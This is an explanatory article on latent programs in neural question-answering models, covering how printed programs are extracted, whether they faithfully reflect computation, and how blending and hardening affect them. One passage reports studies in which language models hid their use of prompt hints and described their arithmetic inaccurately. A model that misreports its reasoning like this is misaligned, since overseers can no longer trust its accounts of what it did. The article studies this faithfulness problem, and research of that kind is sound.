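# Latent programs as explanations: checking how a neural model reaches an answer by reading its inferred program

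## What a latent program is

A latent program is a sequence or tree of operations that a neural model uses to get from a question to an answer, and that its training data did not contain. Much of the work on such programs concerns questions about tables, images and short texts that take several steps to answer, such as finding some rows, comparing them and counting what remains. An ordinary neural network may well go through similar steps, but they are implicit in its arithmetic, and researchers have to recover them after training. Other models select named operations one after another and run them, so anyone can print the list and read it as an account of how the model got its answer.

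A list of steps is appealing because a reader can check each one, while a bare answer gives no steps to check. It is harder to say whether the list counts as an explanation.

### A medal table

Take an invented table of medals:

| Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Norland | 9 | 4 |
| Estavia | 6 | 8 |
| Quill | 2 | 5 |

One program that answers the question "which nation won the most gold medals?" is "pick the row with the largest gold value, then print its nation". Each named step of a program is an operation, so this program has two. The result that one operation passes to the next is an intermediate value, which can be a set of rows, a number or a set of regions in an image.

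| Step | Operation | Column | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick the row with the largest value | gold | all three rows | the Norland row (intermediate value) |
| 2 | print | nation | the Norland row | "Norland" (answer) |

Real models use these same operations. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network of that name with a few built-in arithmetic and logic operations, and tested it mostly on tables of random numbers. A follow-up, *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016), applied the network to real tables and gave it 15 operations, including "argmax" (pick the largest) and "print". For the question "which section is longest?", the trained model selected argmax on a column of kilometers and then print on a column of names, which is the medal program with different column headings.

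Neural Programmer stores its intermediate value as a list with one number per row, which starts at (1, 1, 1) because every row begins as selected. Argmax takes each row's number, subtracts the numbers of all rows with a higher value in the chosen column, and replaces any negative result with zero. No row has a higher value than Norland's 9, so Norland keeps its 1. Estavia's number falls to 0 after 1 is subtracted, and Quill's falls to -1 after 2 is subtracted, which argmax replaces with 0. Print then copies the result, (1, 0, 0), onto the nation column, leaving "Norland" as the only selected cell. A person wrote this procedure, and training does not change it. The network learns when to use it and on which column.

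### Why the program is latent

For the medal question, a training example would consist of the question, the table and the word "Norland". It would not include argmax or identify the gold column. The program is called latent because, in statistics, a latent quantity is one that a model assumes but the data do not record. Neelakantan and colleagues trained on 50,000 such triples generated from templates, and the 2016 follow-up used about 10,000 questions on real tables.

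The main reason for working this way is cost. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) explain in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* that only people who know a formal language can write the correct program for a question, while almost anyone can supply the answer.

Neural Programmer's designers still had to supply the list of operations, including their readable names. Some newer systems learn the operations too. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a model that trains on inputs and outputs alone. Its program consists of learned tokens, each of which acts as an operation on an intermediate state. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), both the program and the chain of states it passes through are latent. These models need less from their designers, but their programs print as strings of codes,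 and the reader has to work out what each code does.

The usual way to write down the relation between programs and answers is a sum:

p(answer | question, data) = sum over programs z of p(z | question, data) × p(answer | z, data)

The probability of an answer is a sum over every possible program. Each term is the probability that the model selects the program for this question and this data, multiplied by the probability that running it on the data gives the answer. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) train their model on this quantity in *From Language to Programs*, using one symbol for both the question and the data. Goldman and colleagues use a version that keeps the data separate. When fixed code runs the program, the second probability is always 1 or 0, since the program either gives that answer or doesn't. The sum is then the total probability of all the programs that give the answer.

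Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to "largest gold, print nation", 0.3 to "largest silver, print nation" and 0.1 to "take the first row, print nation". The silver program returns Estavia and the other two return Norland, so the model gives Norland 0.7 and Estavia 0.3. Training on the answer "Norland" raises the 0.7. The formula treats the gold and first-row programs as equally correct, although the first-row program is spurious, meaning that it gives the right answer here by a procedure that does not match the question. Someone who reads only the most likely program sees what contributes 0.6 of Norland's 0.7 and misses the 0.1 from the first-row program.

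In practice, nobody computes the whole sum. Guu and colleagues count more than 10^15 well-formed programs in one of their three domains, and Goldman and colleagues add up only the programs that a search finds. Neural Programmer avoids listing programs by blending the outputs of all operations at each step during training (soft selection). After training, it runs only the most probable operation at each step (hard selection).

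### What a latent program is not

Every neural network is a program in a trivial sense, because it applies additions, multiplications and a few other simple functions in a set order. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that a graph of these operations could completely describe a large language model, but argue that it would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. No node in the graph stands for "gold". The graph also stays much the same from one question to the next while the numbers in it change, whereas a question about the fewest silver medals calls for a different latent program.

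Neural Programmer contains both kinds of graph. It represents words and operations as vectors of 256 numbers, and ordinary network arithmetic on those vectors scores each operation and each column before argmax runs. The program shows which operations the model ran, but not why argmax scored higher than argmin.

A latent program also differs from code that a language model writes on request, such as a database query for the medal table that an interpreter then runs. The two can work in much the same way, since the model that Guu and colleagues built also produces its program token by token and a separate routine executes it. But their model never saw a program in training and had to find programs that produced the right results, whereas a language model learns to write code from code that people wrote. The language model also outputs its code, so nobody has to infer it.

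Code that an interpreter runs is useful as an explanation because readers can inspect how it produces the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of written reasoning, notes that translating reasoning into symbols avoids unfaithful explanations on structured tasks, but not on open-ended tasks where such translation isn't feasible. Readers still can't see how the model got from the question to the code. In examples from *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), a model sampled a sequence of hidden vectors and then wrote code from them. Different samples for the same problem led to different solution strategies, and the resulting programs could still be correct, so a working program shows only one of the strategies the model could have used.

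Written explanations are easy to mistake for programs because they look so similar. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, often comes in numbered steps, but the answer need not depend on them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The same review describes how an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When researchers asked how it got the result, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

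Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that known cases of unfaithfulness are no reason to reject written reasoning outright. That seems right, because a model that cannot finish a long calculation without writing down the parts has to use what it wrote. Still, researchers have to establish the link between text and answer by testing, and it may hold for one question but not the next. In Neural Programmer the link is built in, so changing the column in the last step from nation to gold changes the output from "Norland" to 9.

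### Module, faithfulness, intervention

Nobody can write fixed code that reliably finds the dogs in a photograph, so for a step like that designers use a module, an operation that a small trained network performs. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "All the dogs are black", which becomes a program that finds the dogs, counts them, keeps only the black ones, counts those, and compares the two numbers. The "find" module gives each candidate region of the image a probability of being a dog. The designers named it for what they intended it to do, but training on final answers does not force it to do that.

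Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will depart from it somewhere. They also argue that a claim that a model is interpretable by design needs testing like any other claim, and this applies to models with readable programs too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness in nearly the same words and still calls it an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests whose results vary across tasks and models.

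An experimenter can test an explanation by intervention, which means changing an internal value of the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a language model that completes "The capital of France is". The experimenter stores the model's internal values, runs the model again on "The capital of Germany is", and overwrites one component with its stored value from the French run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that the answer depends on. In the medal program, the matching intervention replaces the Norland row with the Estavia row after step 1. Step 2 should then print "Estavia", and with fixed code it must. If a model built from modules still answered "Norland", the answer would be reaching the output by a route that the program leaves out.

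### Is it right, and is it what the model did?

A program graph is a diagram of a program in which the nodes are operations and the arrows carry intermediate values. A reader may want to know whether the procedure is right and whether the model followed it. People often confuse these two questions, but the answers can differ.

Checking whether the procedure is right requires the program, the question and some more data, but not the model. If Quill is moved to the top of the medal table, "largest gold, print nation" still returns Norland, but "take the first row, print nation" now returns Quill, so the first-row program was wrong even before the change. One has to examine the model to find out whether it followed the procedure. A model might display the gold program while its answer depends on row order, so the reader sees a correct procedure that the model did not use. Another model might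 display the first-row program and follow it. This second model is no better at reading medal tables, but the program it displays at least shows the fault.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision process from whether it offers a correct argument for the task. Barez and colleagues likewise say that a faithful explanation need not contain sound reasoning, because the model itself can reason badly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. A reader who finds "largest gold, print nation" sensible has judged the procedure but still doesn't know whether the model used it.

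## Finding the most likely program

A reader can judge or test a program only after someone has extracted it from the model. A model that infers programs holds numbers that make many programs more or less likely, rather than one program for each question. The program shown depends on how the designers got from those numbers to a single list of steps. Several systems from 2015 to 2019 do this in different ways, and in some of them the answer comes from a mixture of programs rather than from the one shown.

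### Choosing an operation and a column

Neural Programmer makes two choices at every step, an operation and a column to run it on. A small network, the selector, gives a probability to each option. Neelakantan and colleagues define it with two equations:

probabilities of the operations at step t = softmax(U tanh(W_op [q; h_t]))

probabilities of the columns at step t = softmax(P tanh(W_col [q; h_t]))

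The vector q summarizes the question, h_t summarizes the steps so far, and [q; h_t] joins them end to end. The learned matrices W_op and W_col each map the joined vector to a new vector, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from -1 to 1. U has one row for each operation and P has one row for each column name, so multiplying by U scores every operation and multiplying by P scores every column. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. With two options, a score difference of 0.41 gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99 and 0.01.

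The choices depend on one another through h_t. After each step, another small network updates this vector using the average of the rows of U and the average of the rows of P, both weighted by the selector's probabilities. During training, step 3 therefore follows a blend of all possible versions of step 2 rather than a single definite one.

The row selections and answers are blends too, because soft selection runs every option and weights each output by its probability. This wastes computation, but it makes the answer change smoothly as the probabilities change. Gradient descent, the standard training method, requires this smoothness to work out how to slightly adjust each number in the network to reduce the error.

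Programs in the 2016 version run for 4 steps, and nine of its 15 operations take a column, so the three-column medal table allows 33 choices at each step and 33^4, or about 1.2 million, programs. When Neelakantan and colleagues trained the model with hard selection instead, it failed to learn. They think the likely reason is that a search through millions of programs almost never finds one that gives the right answer, and training has nothing to reinforce until it does.

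After training, hard selection also applies to the softmax that picks which number from the question a comparison should use. One 2015 test question asks for rows with more than 50.32 in one column and less than 20.21 in another. Soft selection with equal weights would use 35.27 in both comparisons, which is not in the question, while hard selection uses one of the question's numbers for each comparison. Hard selection also makes sums and counts exact, which helps explain why the 2015 model could train on tables of 30 to 100 rows and still work on tables of 120 rows with values from twice the range.

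On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about real-world tables, the 2016 model answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly. A conventional system that turns questions into database queries reached 37.1%. A network that read the question and table and wrote the answer directly got only 8.9% on development questions, so the built-in operations helped. About 21% of the questions in one sample could not be answered correctly because of labeling errors and similar problems. Even allowing for that, 34.2% is low, but it is the accuracy of the printed programs themselves, because with hard selection the model's answer is whatever the printed program returns. Some of the right answers still come from programs that would fail on other tables.

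The choice of program also depends on the model's random starting values. Neelakantan and colleagues trained 15 copies of the model that differed only in these values. When they averaged the copies' probabilities at every step, accuracy on the development questions was 37.5%. But at least one copy gave the right answer on 50.5% of those questions. So the copies must often have produced different programs for the same question, and a reader who sees one copy's program can't tell which of its steps another copy's program would share.

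### Choosing the wiring

The choice takes another form in *Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015). The model has a strip of memory cells and a few registers, which hold the values it is working on. At every step it runs the same 14 operations, including read, write, add, less-than and maximum. These operations, which Kurach and colleagues call modules, are fixed functions that training does not change.

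All 14 operations always run, so the model doesn't have to select one. The trained part of the model, called the controller, decides how to connect them. For each input of each operation, it puts softmax weights on the registers and on the outputs of operations earlier in the sequence, and the input is the weighted average of these values. Another set of weights determines what each register holds at the next step. The program consists of the connections with the largest weights, and for a task like copying a list it can be compact enough to draw as a small circuit.

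Averaging is awkward here because the values are often memory addresses. The average of address 2 and address 6 is address 4, which has nothing to do with either. Kurach and colleagues avoid this by storing every value as a list of probabilities, one for each integer it might be. An operation on two uncertain inputs then gives each result c the total probability of the input pairs that produce c:

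P(output = c) = sum over pairs (a, b) with m(a, b) = c of P(first input = a) × P(second input = b)

This formula treats the two inputs as independent, but they may not be. Suppose a register holds 1 or 2 with equal probability and the wiring adds the register to itself. Any run would produce 2 or 4, but the formula gives probability 0.5 to 3, because it counts both 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. When values are uncertain, the model can therefore give the highest probability to a result that no run of the program could produce.

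### Scoring every tree

*Neural Compositional Denotational Semantics for Question Answering* (Gupta and Lewis, 2018) builds a program by combining the phrases of the question, whereas the previous two models build theirs without reference to the question's grammar. The model answers questions about a set of objects, such as "What is not spherical?". It assigns each word a meaning, which may be a set of objects (for "green") or a vector that controls a module (for "not"). Modules then combine neighboring phrases in pairs until one phrase covers the whole question. This produces a binary tree in which every phrase has an intermediate value that a person can inspect.

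A ten-word question has 4,862 binary trees and a twenty-word question has about 1.8 billion, even before counting the different modules that could join two phrases. Gupta and Lewis handle all of them with a chart, a table that has one entry for each run of neighboring words. Ten words need 55 entries and twenty need 210. The model fills in the short phrases first and gives each longer phrase a score for each type of meaning it could have:

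score(phrase) = sum over splits and modules of score(left part) × score(right part) × e^(θ · f)

Here f records which module joins the parts and which words are at their edges, and θ is a vector of weights that the model learns. Because each entry reuses the entries below it, the entry for the full question contains the sum over all trees, and the model doesn't have to list them. To find the best tree, the model fills in the same chart but keeps the largest term in each entry instead of adding the terms.

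The model computes its answer using the version with the sum. Each phrase's meaning is the average of the meanings from all the ways to build it, weighted by their scores, so every tree contributes something to the answer. For their example programs, Gupta and Lewis print only the highest-scoring tree. These trees look sensible, and one handles "except", a word the designers had not considered while developing the model. But because other trees also contribute, someone would have to run the printed tree alone and compare the results to learn how much of the answer it accounts for.

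The final answer also may not equal the average of the answers from running each tree separately. The chart averages the alternatives for each phrase before passing the result upward, and many modules then apply a nonlinear function to that average. Applying a nonlinear function to an average generally gives a different result from applying it to each value and then averaging.

Still, the trees help with finding faults. Gupta and Lewis attribute most of the model's errors to wrong trees rather than faulty modules. In "Are four red spheres beneath a metallic thing small?", for example, the model grouped "metallic thing small" together. Their diagnosis fits the results on long questions that involve no relations between objects, where the model scored 81.8% and a version trained on an outside parser's trees scored 94.7%. On long questions about relations, however, the model using its own trees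 did better, scoring 85.4% against 74.2%.

### Treating the program as a random variable

Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, start from an explicit account of where questions and answers come from. They treat the program as an unknown quantity that gives rise to both:

p(question, program, answer | image) = p(program) × p(question | program) × p(answer | program, image)

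The first factor is the probability of a program before a question is asked, which Vedantam and colleagues learn from sample programs. A second network gives the probability of a particular question given the program. Modules compute the last factor by running the program on the image.

Someone who uses the model has the question and wants the program, so the calculation has to run backward. Doing that exactly would require a sum over all programs. The designers instead train an inference network, q, that reads the question and gives probabilities to programs directly. This is variational inference, in which a network learns to approximate a distribution that is too expensive to compute. For questions without a program, q learns by maximizing the average, over programs drawn from q, of

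log p(question | program) + β log p(program) − β log q(program | question)

This favors programs from which the second network can reconstruct the question, and programs that are common to begin with. The last term favors spreading probability over several programs instead of putting it all on one. With β = 1, the expression is largest when q equals the true distribution over programs given the question.

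Vedantam and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.1, and their tests on SHAPES, a small set of yes/no questions about colored shapes, show why. The training data included programs for 10% of the distinct questions. Raising β to 1 cut the rate at which the model could reconstruct the question from 83.6% to 8.7%, so the programs carried almost no information about the question. Lowering β to 0 raised reconstruction to 94.3%, but the share of programs that matched the correct ones fell from 60.2% to 23.1%. The programs then preserved the question in a code that a person would usually misread. Answer accuracy was about 75% at both extremes and about 97% in between.

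With a small β, the inference network's probabilities can overstate how sure the model is. Algebra shows that the best q for the expression above is proportional to p(program) × p(question | program)^(1/β), so a β of 0.1 gives an exponent of 10. Suppose two programs are equally common, but one is twice as likely to lead to the question. The correct probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, but with β at 0.1 the best q gives 0.999 and 0.001. The inference network can therefore give a program a probability near 1 when its odds under the rest of the model are only two to one.

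This may help explain why averaging over programs barely improved accuracy. On questions that people had written for CLEVR, a large set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, averaging over 20 sampled programs gave 50.8% accuracy and using a single one gave 50.3%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Vedantam and colleagues suspect that their inference network represents uncertainty poorly. The exponent can't be the only cause, since an older method without this term also gained only about half a point from averaging.

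On the standard CLEVR questions, the approach worked much better. Only 1,000 of the roughly 700,000 training questions came with programs, and the model had to infer the rest. By the end of training, 93.9% of its programs matched the correct ones on development questions, compared with 63.1% for the older method. Its accuracy on the test questions was 97.7%, compared with the older method's 75.7%.

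The same equation also lets a researcher start from an answer and ask which programs could have led to it:

p(program | answer, image) is proportional to p(program) × p(answer | program, image)

Vedantam and colleagues draw programs from p(program), run them on the image and keep those that return the chosen answer. For the answer "yes", they got several different programs that were consistent with one another, and changing the answer to "no" changed the programs sensibly. The results were worse for "small", where one program referred to a large brown metal object that was not in the picture. This could happen because p(program) does not depend on the image. The method also does not use the question, so it shows how the model could reach an answer rather than how it did so for a particular question. To include the question, one would multiply q(program | question) by p(answer | program, image).

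### The best program and the best answer

Hard selection takes the top option at each step and never goes back, so it can miss the program with the highest total probability. Beam search is a common improvement. Murray and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Probabilistic Neural Programs*, use it in a programming library where a neural network scores the options whenever a program reaches a "choose" instruction. The search keeps a fixed number of partial runs, extends each to its next choice, and discards those with the lowest scores. Keeping only one run is equivalent to hard selection. Keeping more makes the search less likely to miss the most probable program, but it can still discard that program early if its first choices score poorly.

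The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Suppose the first choice is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and that A has three possible continuations and B has two.

| First choice | Probability of the continuation | Probability of the program | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | 0.40 | 0.24 | X |
| A (0.6) | 0.35 | 0.21 | X |
| A (0.6) | 0.25 | 0.15 | X |
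| B (0.4) | 0.90 | 0.36 | Y |
| B (0.4) | 0.10 | 0.04 | Y |

Step-by-step choice takes A and then the continuation with probability 0.40, which yields a program of probability 0.24. A beam that keeps two partial runs retains both A and B and finds the most likely program, which has probability 0.36 and gives the answer Y. But the programs that begin with A all give X, and their combined probability is 0.60, so the beam finds a more likely program but a less likely answer than step-by-step choice does.

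If a model chooses X by adding up probabilities, but an interface shows the single most likely program, the reader will see a program that contradicts the answer. The interface could instead show the most likely program among those that return X. That program has a probability of 0.24, or 0.24/0.60 = 0.40 given X. The display would then be consistent with the answer, but most of the probability behind X would still lie with the two hidden programs. How much this matters depends on how different the programs are. They might be trivial variants of one procedure, or one of them might be spurious.

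Murray and Krishnamurthy give an even simpler case in which a program picks 0 or 1, picks 2 or 3, and adds the two numbers. With equal probabilities, each of the four possible runs has a probability of 0.25, so no single run is the most likely. Two of the runs return 3, so 3 is the most likely result, with a probability of 0.5.

Longer programs make the problem worse, because each extra choice divides the probability further and adds another chance of error. Murray and Krishnamurthy tested their approach on questions about food web diagrams, which show what each organism eats. They gave the models the correct program for each question, and the models had to choose the facts the program needed from the diagram, such as whether a label names an organism. The average program required about 35 choices. The best model got 82.5% of choices right when all the earlier ones were correct, but it ran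 only 14.9% of the programs without an error. If every program had exactly 35 choices and the errors were independent, that figure would have been about 0.1%, so the errors were probably concentrated in certain diagrams or in the longer programs.

### Blends that match no program

In the example with X and Y, the programs' answers stay separate and the model combines only the probabilities. Soft selection in Neural Programmer mixes the intermediate values, which can produce a result that none of the programs returns.

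Suppose the question about the medal table is "How many nations won more than 5 gold medals?" The correct answer is 2, since only Norland, with 9, and Estavia, with 6, won more than 5. Suppose also that just before counting, the model gives probability 0.6 to keeping all rows and 0.4 to keeping only the rows with gold above 5.

| | Norland | Estavia | Quill | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows (0.6) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
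| Gold above 5 (0.4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Soft selection | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Hard selection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Soft selection gives a count of 2.6, which is not a possible number of nations. Hard selection keeps all rows and gives 3. A model that mixed only probabilities would answer 3 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. All three outputs come from the same two numbers, but only the 3 from hard selection comes from a program that a reader could follow.

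Training compares the blended count of 2.6 with the correct count of 2 and shifts some probability toward the comparison, so the blended count moves gradually toward 2. The printed program stays the same, and wrong, until the comparison's probability passes 0.5, when it switches to the correct program.

A blend of programs can also give the right answer when none of the programs does. If the model gave a weight of 0.5 to keeping all rows and 0.5 to keeping only the row with the most gold, the programs would return counts of 3 and 1, and the blend would return the correct count, 2. Training on many different tables discourages such coincidences, because the same blend would usually fail on another table, but it doesn't rule out subtler blends that keep working.

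### What happens when the choices harden

To test whether their trained models depended on blending, Kurach and colleagues replaced every softmax over the wiring with a choice of the single largest weight and ran each model again. They expected little to change because they thought fuzziness in the intermediate values would probably spread to the output and raise the training error, so training should remove it.

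They were right for six of the ten tasks, and on those the hardened model gave the same outputs as the original in every test case. It did very badly on the other four.

| Task | Training error of the original model | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Access, increment, copy, reverse, swap, permutation | 0 | same outputs |
| Find the k-th item of a linked list | 0 | error of at least 70% |
| Search a linked list for a value | 0 | error of at least 70% |
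| Merge two sorted lists | 1% | error of at least 70% |
| Follow a path down a binary tree | 0.3% | error of at least 70% |

A model with no errors can fall to an error rate of 70% when hardened, partly because of how Kurach and colleagues scored the original. They let it run with blended values and took the most probable number in each memory cell only at the end. This rounds once, whereas hardening rounds at every connection in every step, and one wrong connection can send all the later steps to the wrong address.

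On the k-th item task and the binary tree task, the original blended models kept low error rates on inputs at least twice as long as any in training. They had therefore learned something general rather than merely memorizing their training cases, but the wiring with the largest weights did not capture it. As an explanation, that wiring would be misleading, because the program it describes fails most of the time while the original model works.

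The test doesn't show whether these models contained a discrete program. Their computation may have depended on the mixture, or they may have contained a good program that rounding failed to recover because a wrong connection had slightly more weight than the right one at a few points. A search over alternative wirings could distinguish the two cases. In either case, the largest weights alone did not reliably show how the models computed their answers.

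### When one program is enough

Kurach and colleagues state their expectation in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the options. It is 0 if one option has probability 1, and 1 bit if two options have probability 0.5 each. The probabilities of the five programs in the example with X and Y have an entropy of about 2.1 bits.

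Low entropy makes it safe to show a single program. In models that mix only probabilities, if the entropy over whole programs is below 1 bit, one program must have a probability above one half, which makes it the most likely program. If fixed code runs it, its answer is also the most likely answer. Step-by-step choice will find this program too, because at every step the option on its path leads to more than half of all the probability. The three programs that differed in the example (the one that step-by-step choice finds, the most likely one and the one behind the most likely answer) are then the same.

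The condition is stricter than it looks because it applies to whole programs. Neural Programmer makes eight main choices, an operation and a column at each of four steps. If the top option has a probability of 0.9 each time, the whole program has a probability of only 0.43. Each choice needs about 0.92 for the program to pass one half. A run with 14 operations and 20 steps, a size that Kurach and colleagues describe as moderate, involves at least 280 connections, and each would need a probability of about 0.9975. In practice the requirement is looser, since many columns and connections have no effect on the output.

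Models that blend intermediate values need still lower entropy, because even a small weight on the wrong option changes the value passed to the next step. If a model gives a weight of 0.99 to keeping all 100 rows of a table and 0.01 to an operation that keeps none, soft selection counts 99 rows. For these models, the safest check is to harden the model and see whether its outputs stay the same, as Kurach and colleagues did.

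Designers can lower entropy during training, but the timing matters. Kurach and colleagues rewarded high entropy at the start, because a model that commits to one connection early can get stuck with it, and they reduced the reward as training went on. For the tasks that failed after hardening, they suggest penalizing the entropy of the registers and memory in the later stages of training. This would make the printed program a better account of the model, but the program could still be incorrect, since a model can assign almost all its probability to a spurious program.

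The same issue affects newer models that don't choose from a list of named operations. For instance, in the 2026 work on latent reasoning with normalizing flows, researchers would have to sample repeatedly to tell whether the strategy behind one program is typical of the model.

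## Drawing the program as a graph of operations and values

Hard selection leaves a single program, but it still needs a layout that a person can follow. A list of steps shows the order in which the operations ran. A program graph also shows which operation used which result, and this can differ from what the order suggests.

### From a list to a graph

In a program graph, each node is a chosen operation, and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever the second uses the first one's output. The graph omits any node whose output nothing uses. Each arrow is labeled with the value that passes along it when the program runs on the question at hand.

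For the question "who had more silver medals, cuba or brazil?", Neelakantan and colleagues report a four-step program from Neural Programmer: argmax on the nation column, select on the nation column, argmax on the silver column, and print on the nation column. Suppose the same program runs on the invented medal table, where Norland has 4 silver medals, Estavia 8 and Quill 5, and the question is "who had more silver medals, Norland or Quill?"

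| Step | Operation | Column | What it uses | Result (Norland, Estavia, Quill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | argmax | nation | all rows | depends on how the model orders names |
| 2 | select | nation | the question and the whole table | (1, 0, 1) |
| 3 | argmax | silver | the rows from step 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | print | nation | the row from step 3 | "Quill" |

Select marks the rows whose entry appears in the question. It looks at the whole table and ignores any rows that an earlier step picked, so no arrow leads from step 1 to step 2. Nothing else uses step 1 either, and it drops out of the drawing:

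```
question + nation column → select → (1, 0, 1) → argmax on silver → (0, 0, 1) → print nation → "Quill"
```

The graph is shorter than the list and easier to check. Estavia has the most silver medals, but select has already excluded it, so argmax compares only Norland's 4 with Quill's 5. Someone who read only the list might wonder what the largest nation name has to do with the question.

Removing steps from a program by eye can mislead the reader. Neural Programmer always runs four steps, and when a question needs fewer, it can fill the rest with reset, an operation that selects every row. Neelakantan and colleagues leave reset out of their printed programs. This is harmless at the start of a program, where every row is already selected. But for "what opponent is listed last on the table?", the model's program was last, reset, last, print. A reader who sees only "last, last, print" would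 think the second "last" works on the row picked by the first, when in fact reset has brought back all the rows and the first "last" has no effect. Both readings lead to the same row here, but if the program had been first, reset, last, print, the reader would expect the first row and the model would print the last one.

A safer method is to start at the answer and work backward, keeping the operation that produced it, then the operations whose results that one used, and so on. An operation that changes something, such as a memory cell, is an exception because it can matter even if nothing uses the value it returns.

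### The Copy circuit

Neural Random-Access Machines need this exception. Their program is the wiring that the controller chooses. Kurach and colleagues publish a complete run of the Copy task on a small model with 12 memory cells and four registers, r1 to r4. Cell 0 holds the number 6, the address where the copy should begin. Cells 1 to 5 hold the list to copy, 2, 10, 6, 8, 9. The other cells and all the registers start at 0.

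From step 2 on, the wiring is the same at every step. Five of the 14 operations are enough to account for the published values:

```
r4                 → READ → value
r4 and r2          → ADD → address
value and address  → WRITE → memory
r3                 → INC (add 1) → MIN (the smaller of this and r2) → new r4
r4                 → new r3
```

Register r2 keeps its value from step to step, and r1 does nothing. Kurach and colleagues' drawing omits operations whose outputs are unused. WRITE returns the value it has just written. Nothing here uses that value, but WRITE has to stay in the drawing because the memory it changes is the model's output.

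The published table gives the registers at the start of each step, along with what READ and WRITE do during it:

| Step | r2 | r3 | r4 | READ | WRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 from cell 0 | 6 to cell 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 from cell 1 | 2 to cell 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 from cell 1 | 2 to cell 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 from cell 2 | 10 to cell 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 from cell 2 | 10 to cell 7 |
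| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 from cell 3 | 6 to cell 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 from cell 3 | 6 to cell 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 from cell 4 | 8 to cell 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 from cell 4 | 8 to cell 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 from cell 5 | 9 to cell 10 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 from cell 5 | 9 to cell 10 |

Seeing the wiring and the values side by side makes each register's job fairly easy to work out. Register r2 holds 5, the distance from each cell in the list to its destination. Registers r3 and r4 take turns moving forward through the list by one. Because only r4 controls reading and writing, the model copies every element twice. A programmer would have used one counter and half as many steps. The finished copy looks the same either way, so it doesn't reveal the duplicated work.

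### Why it works for a list of any length

Kurach and colleagues tested Copy on lists of up to 50 elements, the most their memory allowed, and the model made no mistakes. For longer lists, they went through the wiring by hand and concluded that it works for any length, given enough steps.

They could do this because the controller receives only one number from each register, the probability that the register holds 0. In the hardened model this probability is always 0 or 1, and the controller in this example is a simple network with no memory. Four registers allow only 16 combinations of zero and nonzero, so the controller can produce at most 16 different circuits, however long the list is.

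The published run contains enough to reconstruct an argument for a list of any length n. If the list occupies cells 1 to n and the copy starts at cell n + 1, then after step 1, r2 holds n, r3 holds 0 and r4 holds 1. Step 2 copies the first element and leaves both r3 and r4 at 1. Whenever r3 and r4 both hold some number k smaller than n, the next step copies element k again and raises r4 to k + 1. The step after that copies element k + 1 and raises r3 to k + 1. Both registers then hold k + 1, so the same two steps can repeat until both registers reach n. From step 3 on, r2, r3 and r4 are never 0, so the controller gets the same input and produces the same circuit at every step. The whole copy takes 2n steps.

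The repeating circuit needs a different first step. If it ran while every register held 0, MIN would choose between 1 and 0, r4 would stay at 0, and the model would read cell 0 and write it back forever. The controller therefore produces a slightly different circuit for step 1, which puts 6 − 1 = 5 into r2 and 1 into r4. Kurach and colleagues draw only the repeating circuit and mention the step 1 circuit only in the text, so the drawing omits the setup that the loop needs.

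MIN keeps the model from continuing past the end of the list. It has no effect up to step 10, because r3 is less than r2 and MIN always returns r3 + 1. At step 11 both registers hold 5, and MIN returns 5 where INC alone would have given 6. Kurach and colleagues note that this makes no difference, since the model has already finished copying. The copy begins right after the list, so the distance n in r2 is also the address of the last element. MIN stops r4 there, so any extra steps only copy the last element again.

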